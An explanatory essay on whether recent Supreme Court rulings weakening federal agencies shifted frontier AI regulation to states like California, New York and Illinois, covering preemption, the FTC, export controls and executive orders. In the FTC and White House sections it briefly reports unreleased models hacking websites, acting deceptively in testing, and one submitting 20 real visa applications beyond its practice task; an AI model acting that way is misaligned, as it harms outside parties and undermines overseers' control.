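# Does weaker federal agency authority shift frontier AI governance to the states?

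## The claim and the law behind it

In the United States, both the federal government and the states can regulate companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). The states have moved first on the most capable systems, known as frontier models. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315, and no comparable federal rules are in force. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has also narrowed what federal agencies may do under old or vaguely worded statutes. One explanation for the states' lead is that governance of frontier AI passed to them because federal agencies lost authority. Whether that is right depends partly on what authority the Court took away and partly on the rules that decide when federal law displaces state law.

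### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. Congress may tell an agency to write rules, inspect companies or punish violations. It may also leave policy choices to the agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets out how agencies must make rules and when federal courts may set them aside, for example when an agency goes beyond its statute or acts arbitrarily.

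Many disputes over agency power start with a vague phrase in a statute. The Clean Air Act required permits when a company built or modified a "stationary source" of pollution, but it didn't make clear whether a "source" was each piece of equipment or the whole plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose the whole plant, so a company could add a polluting machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld that choice and gave judges a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the specific question in dispute. If it had, the judge followed Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the words differently.

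*After Chevron*, by Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin of the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, points out that this doctrine, known as Chevron deference, changed the outcome only where a court thought the agency's reading reasonable but not the best one. Still, courts invoked it often. Dissenting in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan counted at least 70 cases in which the Supreme Court had upheld an agency's reasonable reading, and cited a tally of more than 18,000 federal decisions that mention *Chevron*.

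Agencies found the doctrine especially useful for new technology, because Congress rarely updates a statute when an industry changes. In *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, a July 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball gave three examples of regulation that relied on the doctrine openly or tacitly: the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for drones, the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules (and their repeal), and the Department of Transportation's oversight of self-driving vehicles. An agency that wanted to regulate AI models under a statute older than the models would have been in much the same position.

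### What the Court changed

The Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned another part of the Clean Air Act, under which the EPA sets emission standards for power plants that reflect the "best system of emission reduction". The Obama administration's EPA read "system" to include generation shifting, which means moving electricity production from coal plants to cleaner sources, and set its emission caps for existing plants on that basis. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, the Court held that Congress had not clearly given the EPA the authority to make a decision of such economic and political significance.

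That result rests on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that in "extraordinary cases" an agency needs more than a merely plausible basis in the text and must point to "clear congressional authorization" (excerpted in Barnett and Blackman's 2022 casebook supplement, *Constitutional Law*). It is much less clear what makes a question major. A Cato Institute commentary, *West Virginia v. EPA*, criticised Roberts for giving lower courts little guidance, but found the general warning clear enough that agencies should not expect to build sweeping new programmes on old, ambiguous language. The Court has used similar reasoning against a workplace vaccination-or-testing rule and student loan forgiveness.

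*Loper Bright* applies to ordinary cases too. The National Marine Fisheries Service had required fishing boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch on board. A federal appeals court found the fisheries statute ambiguous and, following *Chevron*, accepted the agency's reading. Six justices then overruled *Chevron*. Roberts relied on the APA, which requires reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that Congress may have overlooked the question and that many ambiguities are probably accidents, so an ambiguity is not a grant of power to the agency. On this view, even an unclear statute has a best reading, and the court must find that reading for itself.

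An agency that applies an old statute to AI now needs clear authorization from Congress if a court considers the question major. On other questions, the agency's reading of the statute must be the best one, whereas a reasonable reading was once enough.

The Court kept the results of its earlier *Chevron* cases in place, and reliance on *Chevron* is not by itself a reason to overturn them. But many agency rules were never tested in such a case. Bamberger and colleagues note that three days after *Loper Bright*, the Court also held that the time limit for challenging a rule starts when the rule injures the challenger, not when the agency adopts it. Newly affected companies can therefore challenge quite old rules.

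### What the agencies kept

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and courts must respect the grant. The Supreme Court cited a statute that lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define "substantial safety hazard" by regulation, and another that directs the EPA to regulate certain power plant emissions if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". In such cases, judges decide how far the grant extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it, but they do not remake the policy choice. A future Congress could write the same kind of clause for AI.

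Courts also still defer to agencies' fact-finding. Under the APA, a court may reject an agency's findings of fact in a formal proceeding only if substantial evidence does not support them. An agency's legal view can still persuade judges, who weigh it under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944) by how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. The view counts for more when it dates from the passage of the statute or rests on facts within the agency's expertise. *Skidmore* helps an agency less with a novel technology, because an agency that reads an old statute in a new way can hardly claim that it has always read it that way.

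Lawyers disagree about how much difference this will make. In *Chevron's Legacy* (2025), the Stanford law professor Mila Sohoni argued that agencies could keep much of their old discretion under *Loper Bright* if judges are willing to find delegations of authority in statutes that don't use any set wording. Others expect the six justices in the majority to resist anything that resembles a return to *Chevron*. Sohoni quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who guessed that a 3 or 4 percent increase in how often courts strike down agency actions would be surprisingly small, and a 30 or 40 percent increase shockingly large.

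### Penalties and juries

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024), decided the day before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court limited how agencies punish. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, of fraud. It chose to try the case before its own administrative law judge, without a jury, though it could have sued in federal court. The SEC ordered Jarkesy and his firm to pay $300,000.

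Six justices held that this violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law". Their main reason was that civil penalties punish and deter, and historically only courts of law could impose that kind of remedy. They also reasoned that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud. The SEC may still seek penalties, but only in court. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the reasoning could endanger more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose civil penalties.

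An exception covers "public rights", matters that Congress may assign to an agency without a jury, such as immigration and customs. The justices also left in place *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 decision that allowed in-house penalties for breaches of workplace safety rules because those rules created duties unknown to the common law. Lower courts have since been working out where to draw the line between fraud-like claims and technical safety rules.

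In June 2026 the Court narrowed *Jarkesy*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four mobile carriers to pay penalties over their handling of customers' location data, including about $57 million from AT&T and $80 million from T-Mobile. The carriers argued that *Jarkesy* entitled them to a jury trial first. The justices disagreed, eight to one, because an FCC penalty order is not binding. The Congressional Research Service explains in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) that a carrier can refuse to pay without facing interest or any other legal sanction, and the Justice Department must then sue and prove the case anew before a jury. An agency can therefore investigate, hold a hearing and set a penalty, as long as a jury trial is available before the money is due. If the carrier refuses to pay, however, the agency must rely on the Justice Department, which may have other priorities.

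The Congressional Research Service found in *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) that appeals courts apply *Jarkesy* differently. The Third Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration keep its in-house penalties for breaches of hazardous cargo rules, comparing those rules to the safety code in *Atlas Roofing*. But it stopped the Labor Department from penalising a farm in-house for breaching its workers' employment terms, because that claim looked like an ordinary contract suit. By September 2026 the Supreme Court had agreed to review the farm case, *Sun Valley Orchard v. Department of Labor*.

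In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit extended *Jarkesy* in *Intuit v. Federal Trade Commission*, holding that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must go to court to act against deceptive advertising, even when it seeks only an order to stop, not a penalty. The FTC's general ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices covers most businesses, including AI developers. The decision binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and the government did not ask the Supreme Court to review it.

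### What states may do without permission

States have general authority to legislate for health, safety and welfare, while Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. A state may therefore regulate AI developers without authorization from Congress. Its law must stay within constitutional limits, such as the protection of free speech, and federal law can preempt (override) it.

Preemption takes two main forms. In express preemption, Congress bars states by statute from regulating a given subject. In implied preemption, the statute contains no such ban, but a court infers that it displaces state law. The court may do so because a company cannot obey both laws at once, because the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or because federal regulation is so complete that it occupies the whole field. Nuclear safety is the usual example of an occupied field. Federal agencies can sometimes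 also preempt state law through rules or orders, if Congress has given them that power.

A federal standard can be a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more, as the federal minimum wage does. A ceiling stops states from going further. A federal AI law could therefore leave stricter state laws in place or override them, depending on which kind Congress chose. If Congress passes nothing and no agency acts, there is normally no federal rule to preempt state law.

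*Loper Bright* does not bind state courts when they interpret state statutes. About half the states still have some version of *Chevron* deference for their own agencies, according to Stand Together's *How Loper Bright could transform state lawmaking*, and seven have abolished it by legislation or constitutional amendment.

### The claim in four links

The claim concerns frontier models, which the state laws define as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to reach that number. President Biden's earlier executive order on AI required companies that trained models above the same threshold to report to the Commerce Department, according to Hyperdimensional. Few companies train models on this scale. The state laws' heavier duties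 apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

Stated in full, the claim is a chain of four links:

1. Federal agencies lost interpretive room, because courts no longer accept a merely reasonable reading of a vague statute.
2. For that reason, no federal rules for frontier models appeared.
3. States acted because Washington had not.
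4. Washington is also less able to stop the states, because an agency that wants to override state law has to find the authority for that in a statute as well, and courts will not defer to its reading.

Parts of this chain were in print within days of *Loper Bright*. Kagan's dissent contained the most prominent early version of the first link, a development she regretted. She asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?", one of several questions she thought expert agencies should answer. However, she expected judges to take over the agencies' role and did not mention state legislatures. Murdick and Daniels (2024), two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, came close to the second link in *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers' efforts*, published on 11 July 2024. They wrote that the Court had weakened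 agencies just as the government was working out how to govern AI, and that a partisan Congress could hardly write unambiguous laws on so complex a technology. They also saw an opening for more flexible governance, built on incident reporting and existing powers.

Ball thought *Loper Bright* was legally correct but expected it to make federal AI policy harder, since judges could now interpret the same old statutes inconsistently. He also said the decision had little or no bearing on SB 1047, a frontier AI bill then before California's legislature. Chevron deference concerned federal agencies and federal statutes, and SB 1047 was a state bill.

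The writers who welcomed a shift to the states were mostly not writing about AI. An opinion column in Governing, a magazine about state and local government, called the decision a chance for states to regulate more, and named housing, education, land use and transportation as likely areas. Stand Together, a philanthropic network that includes the Charles Koch Foundation, announced "a return to federalism". Both also touched on the fourth link. The column said states had struggled to challenge federal regulations under *Chevron*. Stand Together quoted Tony Woodlief of the State Policy Network, who hoped better-equipped state legislatures could obstruct undue federal intrusion. Neither discussed whether a federal agency could preempt a state's AI law.

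## Did the court rulings cause the lack of federal frontier AI rules?

No court has struck down a federal rule on frontier AI models. If the Supreme Court's decisions explain the lack of such rules, they must have done so indirectly, by leading agencies to abandon planned rules or discouraging them from planning any. Three existing federal powers could apply to frontier developers: the Defense Production Act, the FTC's authority over unfair or deceptive practices, and export controls. Federal officials have applied all three to AI companies since 2023, so there is a record of the obstacles they faced.

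### The Defense Production Act

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, created the first federal reporting duty for frontier models. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run and how it protected the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from theft. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Boak (2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*) reported in January 2024 that the safety reports were about to start. The administration was then also looking at legislation in Congress.

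The Defense Production Act of 1950 helps the government steer industry towards national defence. It lets the President demand any reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, and it expressly covers studies of how well American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department already used this power to survey manufacturers. Wilfully refusing to report is a crime that the government must prove in court anyway, so *Jarkesy* makes no difference here.

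Before *Loper Bright*, a court would probably have accepted the Commerce Department's view that the Act covers AI developers. A judge must now decide that question independently, but the government would still have a good case. The words "necessary or appropriate" closely resemble a clause that the Supreme Court gave as an example of Congress granting discretion. Days after the ruling, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the Act "unambiguously allows" a basic reporting duty.

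Some Republicans in Congress and some trade groups objected that Biden had turned a statute about wartime production into a tool for regulating software. The major questions doctrine would probably not have helped them much against a duty that applied to a handful of companies and did not dictate how they built their models. The doctrine would have been a serious obstacle if the Commerce Department had used the same clause to license models or block their release.

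Ball worried more about informal pressure. Once companies were submitting reports, an official could email a company to object to a safety practice or to suggest holding back a model until after an election. Only the company could sue, and Ball was not sure on what grounds. *Loper Bright* might then push agencies towards such informal methods, which courts can barely review.

The Commerce Department continued to work on the reporting duty after *Loper Bright*. On 11 September 2024, less than eleven weeks after the decision, it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The department expected no more than 15 companies to be large enough to file.

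The Commerce Department never finalised its rule because the presidency changed hands. At a campaign rally in December 2023, when *Chevron* was still good law, Donald Trump promised to cancel Biden's order. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI.

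### Unfair or deceptive practices

The FTC's ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" dates from 1938. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Congress defined an unfair practice in 1994 as one likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A developer that exaggerates how carefully it tests its models could be deceiving customers, and one that releases a model with poor safeguards might be acting unfairly. The statute fits less well when the danger is to the general public, for example if a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

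The end of Chevron deference changes little in cases against individual companies. In 2015 the hotel chain Wyndham argued that poor data security could not count as an unfair practice. The Third Circuit interpreted the statute without deferring to the FTC and rejected the argument. A court is also unlikely to apply the major questions doctrine to a claim that one company lied about its safety testing.

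FTC orders do have to be specific about what a company must do. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to keep its data security "reasonable", because the order was too vague to enforce. An order to run a "reasonable" AI safety programme could fail for the same reason.

A rule for the whole industry would be much less likely to succeed. In August 2024 a federal judge in Texas set aside the FTC's ban on non-compete clauses in employment contracts. The FTC had relied on its competition powers, but the judge cited *Loper Bright* and found that the FTC Act gave the agency no power to make such a rule. Congress authorised consumer protection rules in 1975 but required extra notices and hearings that can stretch the process over years. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the FTC could not use its usual route to court to recover money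 for consumers. The 1975 requirements and the 2021 ruling both predate *West Virginia v. EPA*.

The White House also held the FTC back. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of Biden-era FTC investigations and orders that might "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025, without any court telling it to, the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

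Ten months later, on 14 October 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to two of the leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency acted after several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in testing. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs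 its models.

This suggests that agencies can still do a lot with old, broad statutes, since the FTC is applying a phrase from 1938 to the most advanced AI systems. *Loper Bright* barely affects the FTC's power to collect evidence. Courts generally enforce its demands for documents if the inquiry is within the agency's authority and the documents are reasonably relevant. FTC investigations often end in settlements, which can bind a company for 20 years. The agency could therefore change how Anthropic or OpenAI handles safety without writing a rule or winning a trial.

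The FTC's investigation of two companies does not require other developers to publish a safety plan or report an incident, as federal rules could. If the companies do not settle, the FTC may have to sue in federal court, as the Fifth Circuit now requires in deceptive advertising cases. States have similar powers. Curi noted that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its first demands, alleging that the company had misled users about its chatbot's safety.

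### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President restrict exports of goods, software and technology for reasons of national security and foreign policy. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that limited exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, required licences to send the weights of certain frontier models abroad. The rule used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and exempted models whose weights are public.

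*Loper Bright* has little effect on export controls. Chief Justice Roberts based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted export controls from the Act's provisions on judicial review. A company could still argue that the Commerce Department had plainly exceeded the 2018 statute or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win.

The major questions doctrine is a less predictable threat. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy. But in February 2026 the Court held that a 1977 emergency powers statute did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the doctrine. That statute does not mention tariffs, whereas the 2018 statute mentions exports of software and technology. The 2018 statute also tells the government to identify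 "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, a description that fits model weights fairly well.

No court had to rule on the export rule because the Trump administration abandoned it first. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Officials said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Even if it had survived, it would not have replaced the state laws, because it covered only exports. A developer could still have trained a model and offered it to Americans without publishing anything about its safety.

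### The order of events

*Loper Bright* came too late to explain some of what happened, and federal agencies acted on frontier AI after it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | Supreme Court decides *West Virginia v. EPA* |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 7 February 2024 | California's SB 1047 is introduced |
| 28 June 2024 | Supreme Court decides *Loper Bright* |
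| 11 September 2024 | Commerce Department proposes its reporting rule |
| 15 January 2025 | Commerce Department publishes its export rule for model weights |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce Department announces the end of the export rule |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order for voluntary access to frontier models |
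| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 |
| October 2026 | White House demands incident reports; FTC subpoenas Anthropic and OpenAI |

SB 1047 had already passed the California Senate when the Court decided *Loper Bright*. California's first attempt to regulate frontier models therefore began while federal agencies still had *Chevron* deference and the Commerce Department was collecting reports from the same companies under Biden's order.

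States were also passing more AI laws overall. Stanford University's AI Index counted one state AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. *Loper Bright* cannot have started that trend, though it might have added to it.

The timing of *West Virginia v. EPA* makes it a more plausible cause. The Court decided it five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so federal lawyers had the major questions doctrine in mind from the beginning. They also had years of warning about *Chevron*. Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional that the Supreme Court had not used it to decide a case since 2016.

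### Congress and the White House

Congress never passed a law giving an agency authority over frontier models, before or after *Loper Bright*. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for advanced AI in September 2023, but their proposal did not become law. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill that would have the defence secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors. The bill would cover only companies that sell to the military, and it had not yet become law.

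*Chevron* deference only helped agencies that had a statute to interpret. New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference*, written soon after the decision, makes one of the stronger cases that the court rulings are to blame for the lack of rules. It argues that Congress lacks the expertise to write detailed AI laws, that judges with no technical training will now settle what those laws mean, and that this will significantly hinder regulation. But it also observes that no federal agency had specific authority over AI. That was just as true under *Chevron*. Much of the argument concerns laws that Congress might pass, so it does little to explain why there were no rules in 2025.

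Still, the rulings made it more costly for Congress to do nothing, because agencies now have less room to make do with old statutes.

The White House had the most immediate effect. Its reasons were economic policy and competition with China, and they did not depend on what courts would allow. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models, telling reporters that it might have endangered America's lead over China, according to Newsday. The draft had asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and companies had complained of overregulation.

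The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the period to at most 30 days and made participation voluntary. The National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to be covered, mainly by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order also says that its section on frontier models must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or approval before release. The motive for that clause seems to be opposition to regulation, since the order's opening section praises the administration for refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", though worry about the major questions doctrine could also explain it. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that White House officials contrasted this approach with Biden's, which they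 called top-down. In September the vice president still described cooperation with AI companies as preferable to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Within two weeks the White House had changed its approach. In early October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and looked for the real one when the practice form failed to load. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force that the FTC's chair helps lead, responded by telling all AI companies to report such incidents immediately and fix the harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this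 in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI developers.

This turn reflected a change in the administration's view of the risk after a run of embarrassing incidents. No change in legal doctrine explains it, since the Supreme Court had not restored Chevron deference between June and October.

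It is less clear how binding the new duty is. The task force called reporting a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A few days later, three federal agencies published detailed practices for handling incidents, including how to preserve evidence and share near-misses with the government, but Hoefer notes that these are voluntary. If the White House wants penalties, the Defense Production Act is the obvious law to use, since Biden's officials already used it to require reports from the same companies.

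If the Court had kept *Chevron*, Trump would still have revoked Biden's order, and agencies under his appointees would have had more freedom to read their own powers narrowly. Chevron deference protected deregulation too. The 1984 case upheld a looser pollution rule from the Reagan administration. If Trump had kept Biden's order, the Commerce Department would probably have finished its reporting rule even after *Loper Bright*, and it would have had a fair chance of defending the rule in court. The White House's decision therefore explains the loss of the reporting duty much more than *Loper Bright* does. Congress is more responsible for the lack of stronger rules, such as compulsory audits or licences.

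### The reasons state lawmakers gave

State officials have mostly blamed elected politicians in Washington. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling because many of them were captive to special interests that profit from having no regulation. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described the law as part of a state-led push for a national framework. Pritzker also said transparency and accountability were needed, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

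Governor Kathy Hochul made a similar point about New York's RAISE Act, saying that "the federal government lags behind". The California legislature's findings in SB 53 are mostly about AI itself: the risk of catastrophic harm, the uneven quality of what developers publish voluntarily, and the need to tell public authorities promptly when something goes wrong. They do not mention the Supreme Court or weakened federal agencies.

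These statements support the claim's third link, that states acted because the federal government had not, but they don't support the idea that court rulings caused the federal inaction. However, politicians choose their explanations to suit an audience. A Democratic governor gains more from blaming Congress and a Republican president than from discussing administrative law, so the failure to mention *Loper Bright* is fairly weak evidence that it played no part.

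*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, offers similar evidence but also has limits. The researchers found AI committees set up by legislatures or governors in 31 states and analysed the reports that 18 of those states had published. They counted a motive only if the committee stated it as a mission or goal, and a committee could have several. Fifteen of the 18 wanted to ensure responsible governance of AI, 11 wanted economic growth, and 10 wanted to improve government operations. The researchers could not tell which motive mattered most.

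None of the three categories concerns court rulings or federal inaction. Committees may still have discussed them, since the researchers sorted stated goals into broad groups and did not test for legal causes. The researchers did present the lack of federal rules as the background to the states' activity.

The study also offers little evidence about frontier models. The sample included no report from New York, and California's was a 2023 report on generative AI. Only about one in six reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none discussed the risk that an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Frontier laws address dangers of this kind, so their sponsors may have had different motives from the committees.

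### Rules that nobody proposed

Defenders of the claim can reasonably answer much of this evidence by arguing that the Supreme Court could have prevented a good deal of regulation before it was ever proposed. An agency's lawyers usually review an idea long before the public sees it. If they expect a court to strike it down, the agency may drop it, leaving no proposed rule or lawsuit to study.

The Biden administration's choices are consistent with that. It asked companies for voluntary commitments, published guidance, and set up a testing institute that could not compel anyone to cooperate. Its only binding demand on frontier developers was for reporting. Ball relayed the policy analyst Adam Thierer's observation that much of federal AI policy consisted of guidance and recommendations, which avoid the kind of rulemaking that courts review under *Loper Bright*. The lack of penalties in the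 October 2026 demand could reflect the same caution.

But the timing suggests that *Loper Bright* itself deterred little. The Biden administration ended less than seven months after the decision. In that time the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule and issued its export rule for model weights, the two most ambitious federal measures on frontier models up to then. From January 2025 the White House did not want binding rules for frontier developers, so the decision had little to deter until at least the autumn of 2026.

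*West Virginia v. EPA* may have had more influence, because it was already in place when Biden's officials decided how far to regulate. But there are other explanations for their restraint. In 2023 they knew little about what frontier models could do, and it made sense to collect information first. They also worried about slowing an industry in which the United States was ahead. Internal legal advice, or testimony from the officials who drafted the order, could show whether they considered stronger rules and dropped them because of the courts.

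The court rulings could deter agencies more from now on. If the administration decides voluntary practices are not enough, or if a later president wants compulsory audits or approval before release, agency lawyers will have to find the authority for such rules in statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. The major questions doctrine would be a much bigger obstacle to those rules than it was to a reporting duty that covered at most 15 companies.

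## How weaker agencies lose power to override state law

The fourth step in the claim is that the federal government has become less able to stop states from regulating AI. The Supreme Court stated the old rule behind this step in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), writing that a federal agency "literally has no power to act, let alone pre-empt" state law until Congress gives it that power. An agency that cannot regulate a subject therefore usually cannot displace state rules on it. When courts read an agency's statute more narrowly, the agency loses power over both companies and states.

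### Agency preemption before *Loper Bright*

A valid federal regulation can preempt state law as fully as a statute can, even if Congress did not expressly authorise the agency to displace state law. In *Fidelity Federal Savings and Loan v. de la Cuesta* (1982), a federal board let savings and loan associations demand full repayment of a mortgage when the borrower sold the house, but California restricted such demands. The Supreme Court held that the board's regulation overrode California's law. The justices asked only whether the board meant to override state law and whether it was acting within its delegated powers.

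Chevron deference, which the Court created two years later, made it easier for agencies to show that they were acting within their powers. In *Smiley v. Citibank* (1996), a Californian sued over credit card late fees she said violated California law. A federal statute lets a national bank charge customers in any state the interest its home state allows, and the federal bank regulator had defined "interest" to include late fees. The Court deferred to that definition, so the federal statute overrode California's law. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Court held that judges had to defer to the FCC even on whether it had authority to set deadlines for local governments' decisions on wireless towers. Chief Justice Roberts, who later wrote *Loper Bright*, dissented.

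The Court was more cautious when an agency gave an opinion on preemption itself. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a clinic had injected Diana Levine with an anti-nausea drug that entered an artery, and she lost part of an arm to gangrene. A Vermont jury found that the drug's label had not warned strongly enough. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label, and cited a 2006 document in which the FDA said that such lawsuits interfered with its work.

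The Court ruled for Levine, six to three, and gave the FDA's opinion no weight. Congress had not authorised the FDA to preempt state law directly. The FDA had also reversed its long-held position without first asking the states for comment. The justices said that courts may consider an agency's explanation of how a state law affects a federal programme, but the weight they give it depends on how persuasive it is, as under *Skidmore*.

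By 2024, an agency could expect courts to defer to it on what its statute meant, but much less on whether federal law overrode state law. *Loper Bright* then ended deference on the statute's meaning.

### Turčan's argument

*The Bogeyman of Environmental Regulation* (Turčan 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument that the recent decisions also weaken preemption. The article, by University of Hawaiʻi law professor Kamaile Turčan, is about climate policy, but its reasoning applies to any subject on which an agency wants to override states under a vague statute.

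Turčan starts from the presumption against preemption. Since the 1940s, the Supreme Court has said that federal law should not displace states' traditional powers unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose" of Congress. Courts have applied this presumption unevenly. They have often found implied preemption in statutes that don't mention it, which requires them to infer a purpose that is supposed to be clear.

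Turčan next turns to clear-statement rules, which require Congress to use plain words before a court will accept certain results. One is the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Another comes from *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), in which the Court narrowed federal protection of wetlands and said that Congress must use "exceedingly clear language" to significantly change the balance between federal and state power. Turčan reasons that implied preemption by an agency is what these rules are meant to prevent, because it reduces the states' role without clear words from Congress.

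*Loper Bright* then ended *Chevron* deference, the agencies' main help. Under *Chevron*, courts had to choose between the presumption against preemption, which favoured the states, and deference, which favoured the agency. Courts no longer read an ambiguous statute as an implied grant of power to the agency. Turčan concludes that agencies face a "heightened double presumption", one against preemption in general and another against preemption by agencies. On this view, the Court could hardly write the 1982 mortgage opinion today.

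Turčan expects this to leave more room for states. Congress rarely passes explicit instructions, and agencies are less likely to claim preemption without them.

Turčan also acknowledges that valid regulations still preempt inconsistent state laws, and that under the Constitution federal law prevails when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. Turčan says it is too early to predict particular cases, but suspects that the justices may care more about reducing burdens on industry than about protecting states. If so, they might find reasons to hold that federal law preempts a strict state law.

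Turčan probably overstates how little of the 1982 opinion survives. The justices asked whether the board was acting within its delegated powers. A court today would ask the same question but would not defer to the board's answer. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to expressly give agencies discretion. An agency with a broad and clear grant could therefore adopt rules that preempt state law, even if the statute did not mention preemption.

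The argument is also harder to apply to frontier AI than to land use. Consumer protection and public safety are traditional state subjects, which helps California and New York. But frontier AI laws are partly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the federal government has handled national security since the founding. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), a case about oil tankers, the Court declined to apply the presumption against preemption where there was a long history of federal regulation. The outcome of a case might depend on whether the judge sees a frontier AI law as an ordinary safety measure or as a state's attempt to regulate national defence.

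### The FCC and broadband

Broadband regulation is a good test of the principle because the FCC has repeatedly changed its position on its own authority. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking particular websites, slowing them, or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC can impose such rules if broadband is a "telecommunications service" under Title II of the Communications Act, but it has much less power over broadband if it is an "information service" under Title I.

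In 2015 the FCC put broadband under Title II and adopted net neutrality rules. Under new leadership it moved broadband back to Title I, repealed the rules and told states not to adopt their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal, deferring to the FCC's classification under *Chevron*. But it struck down the blanket ban on state rules, writing that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law."

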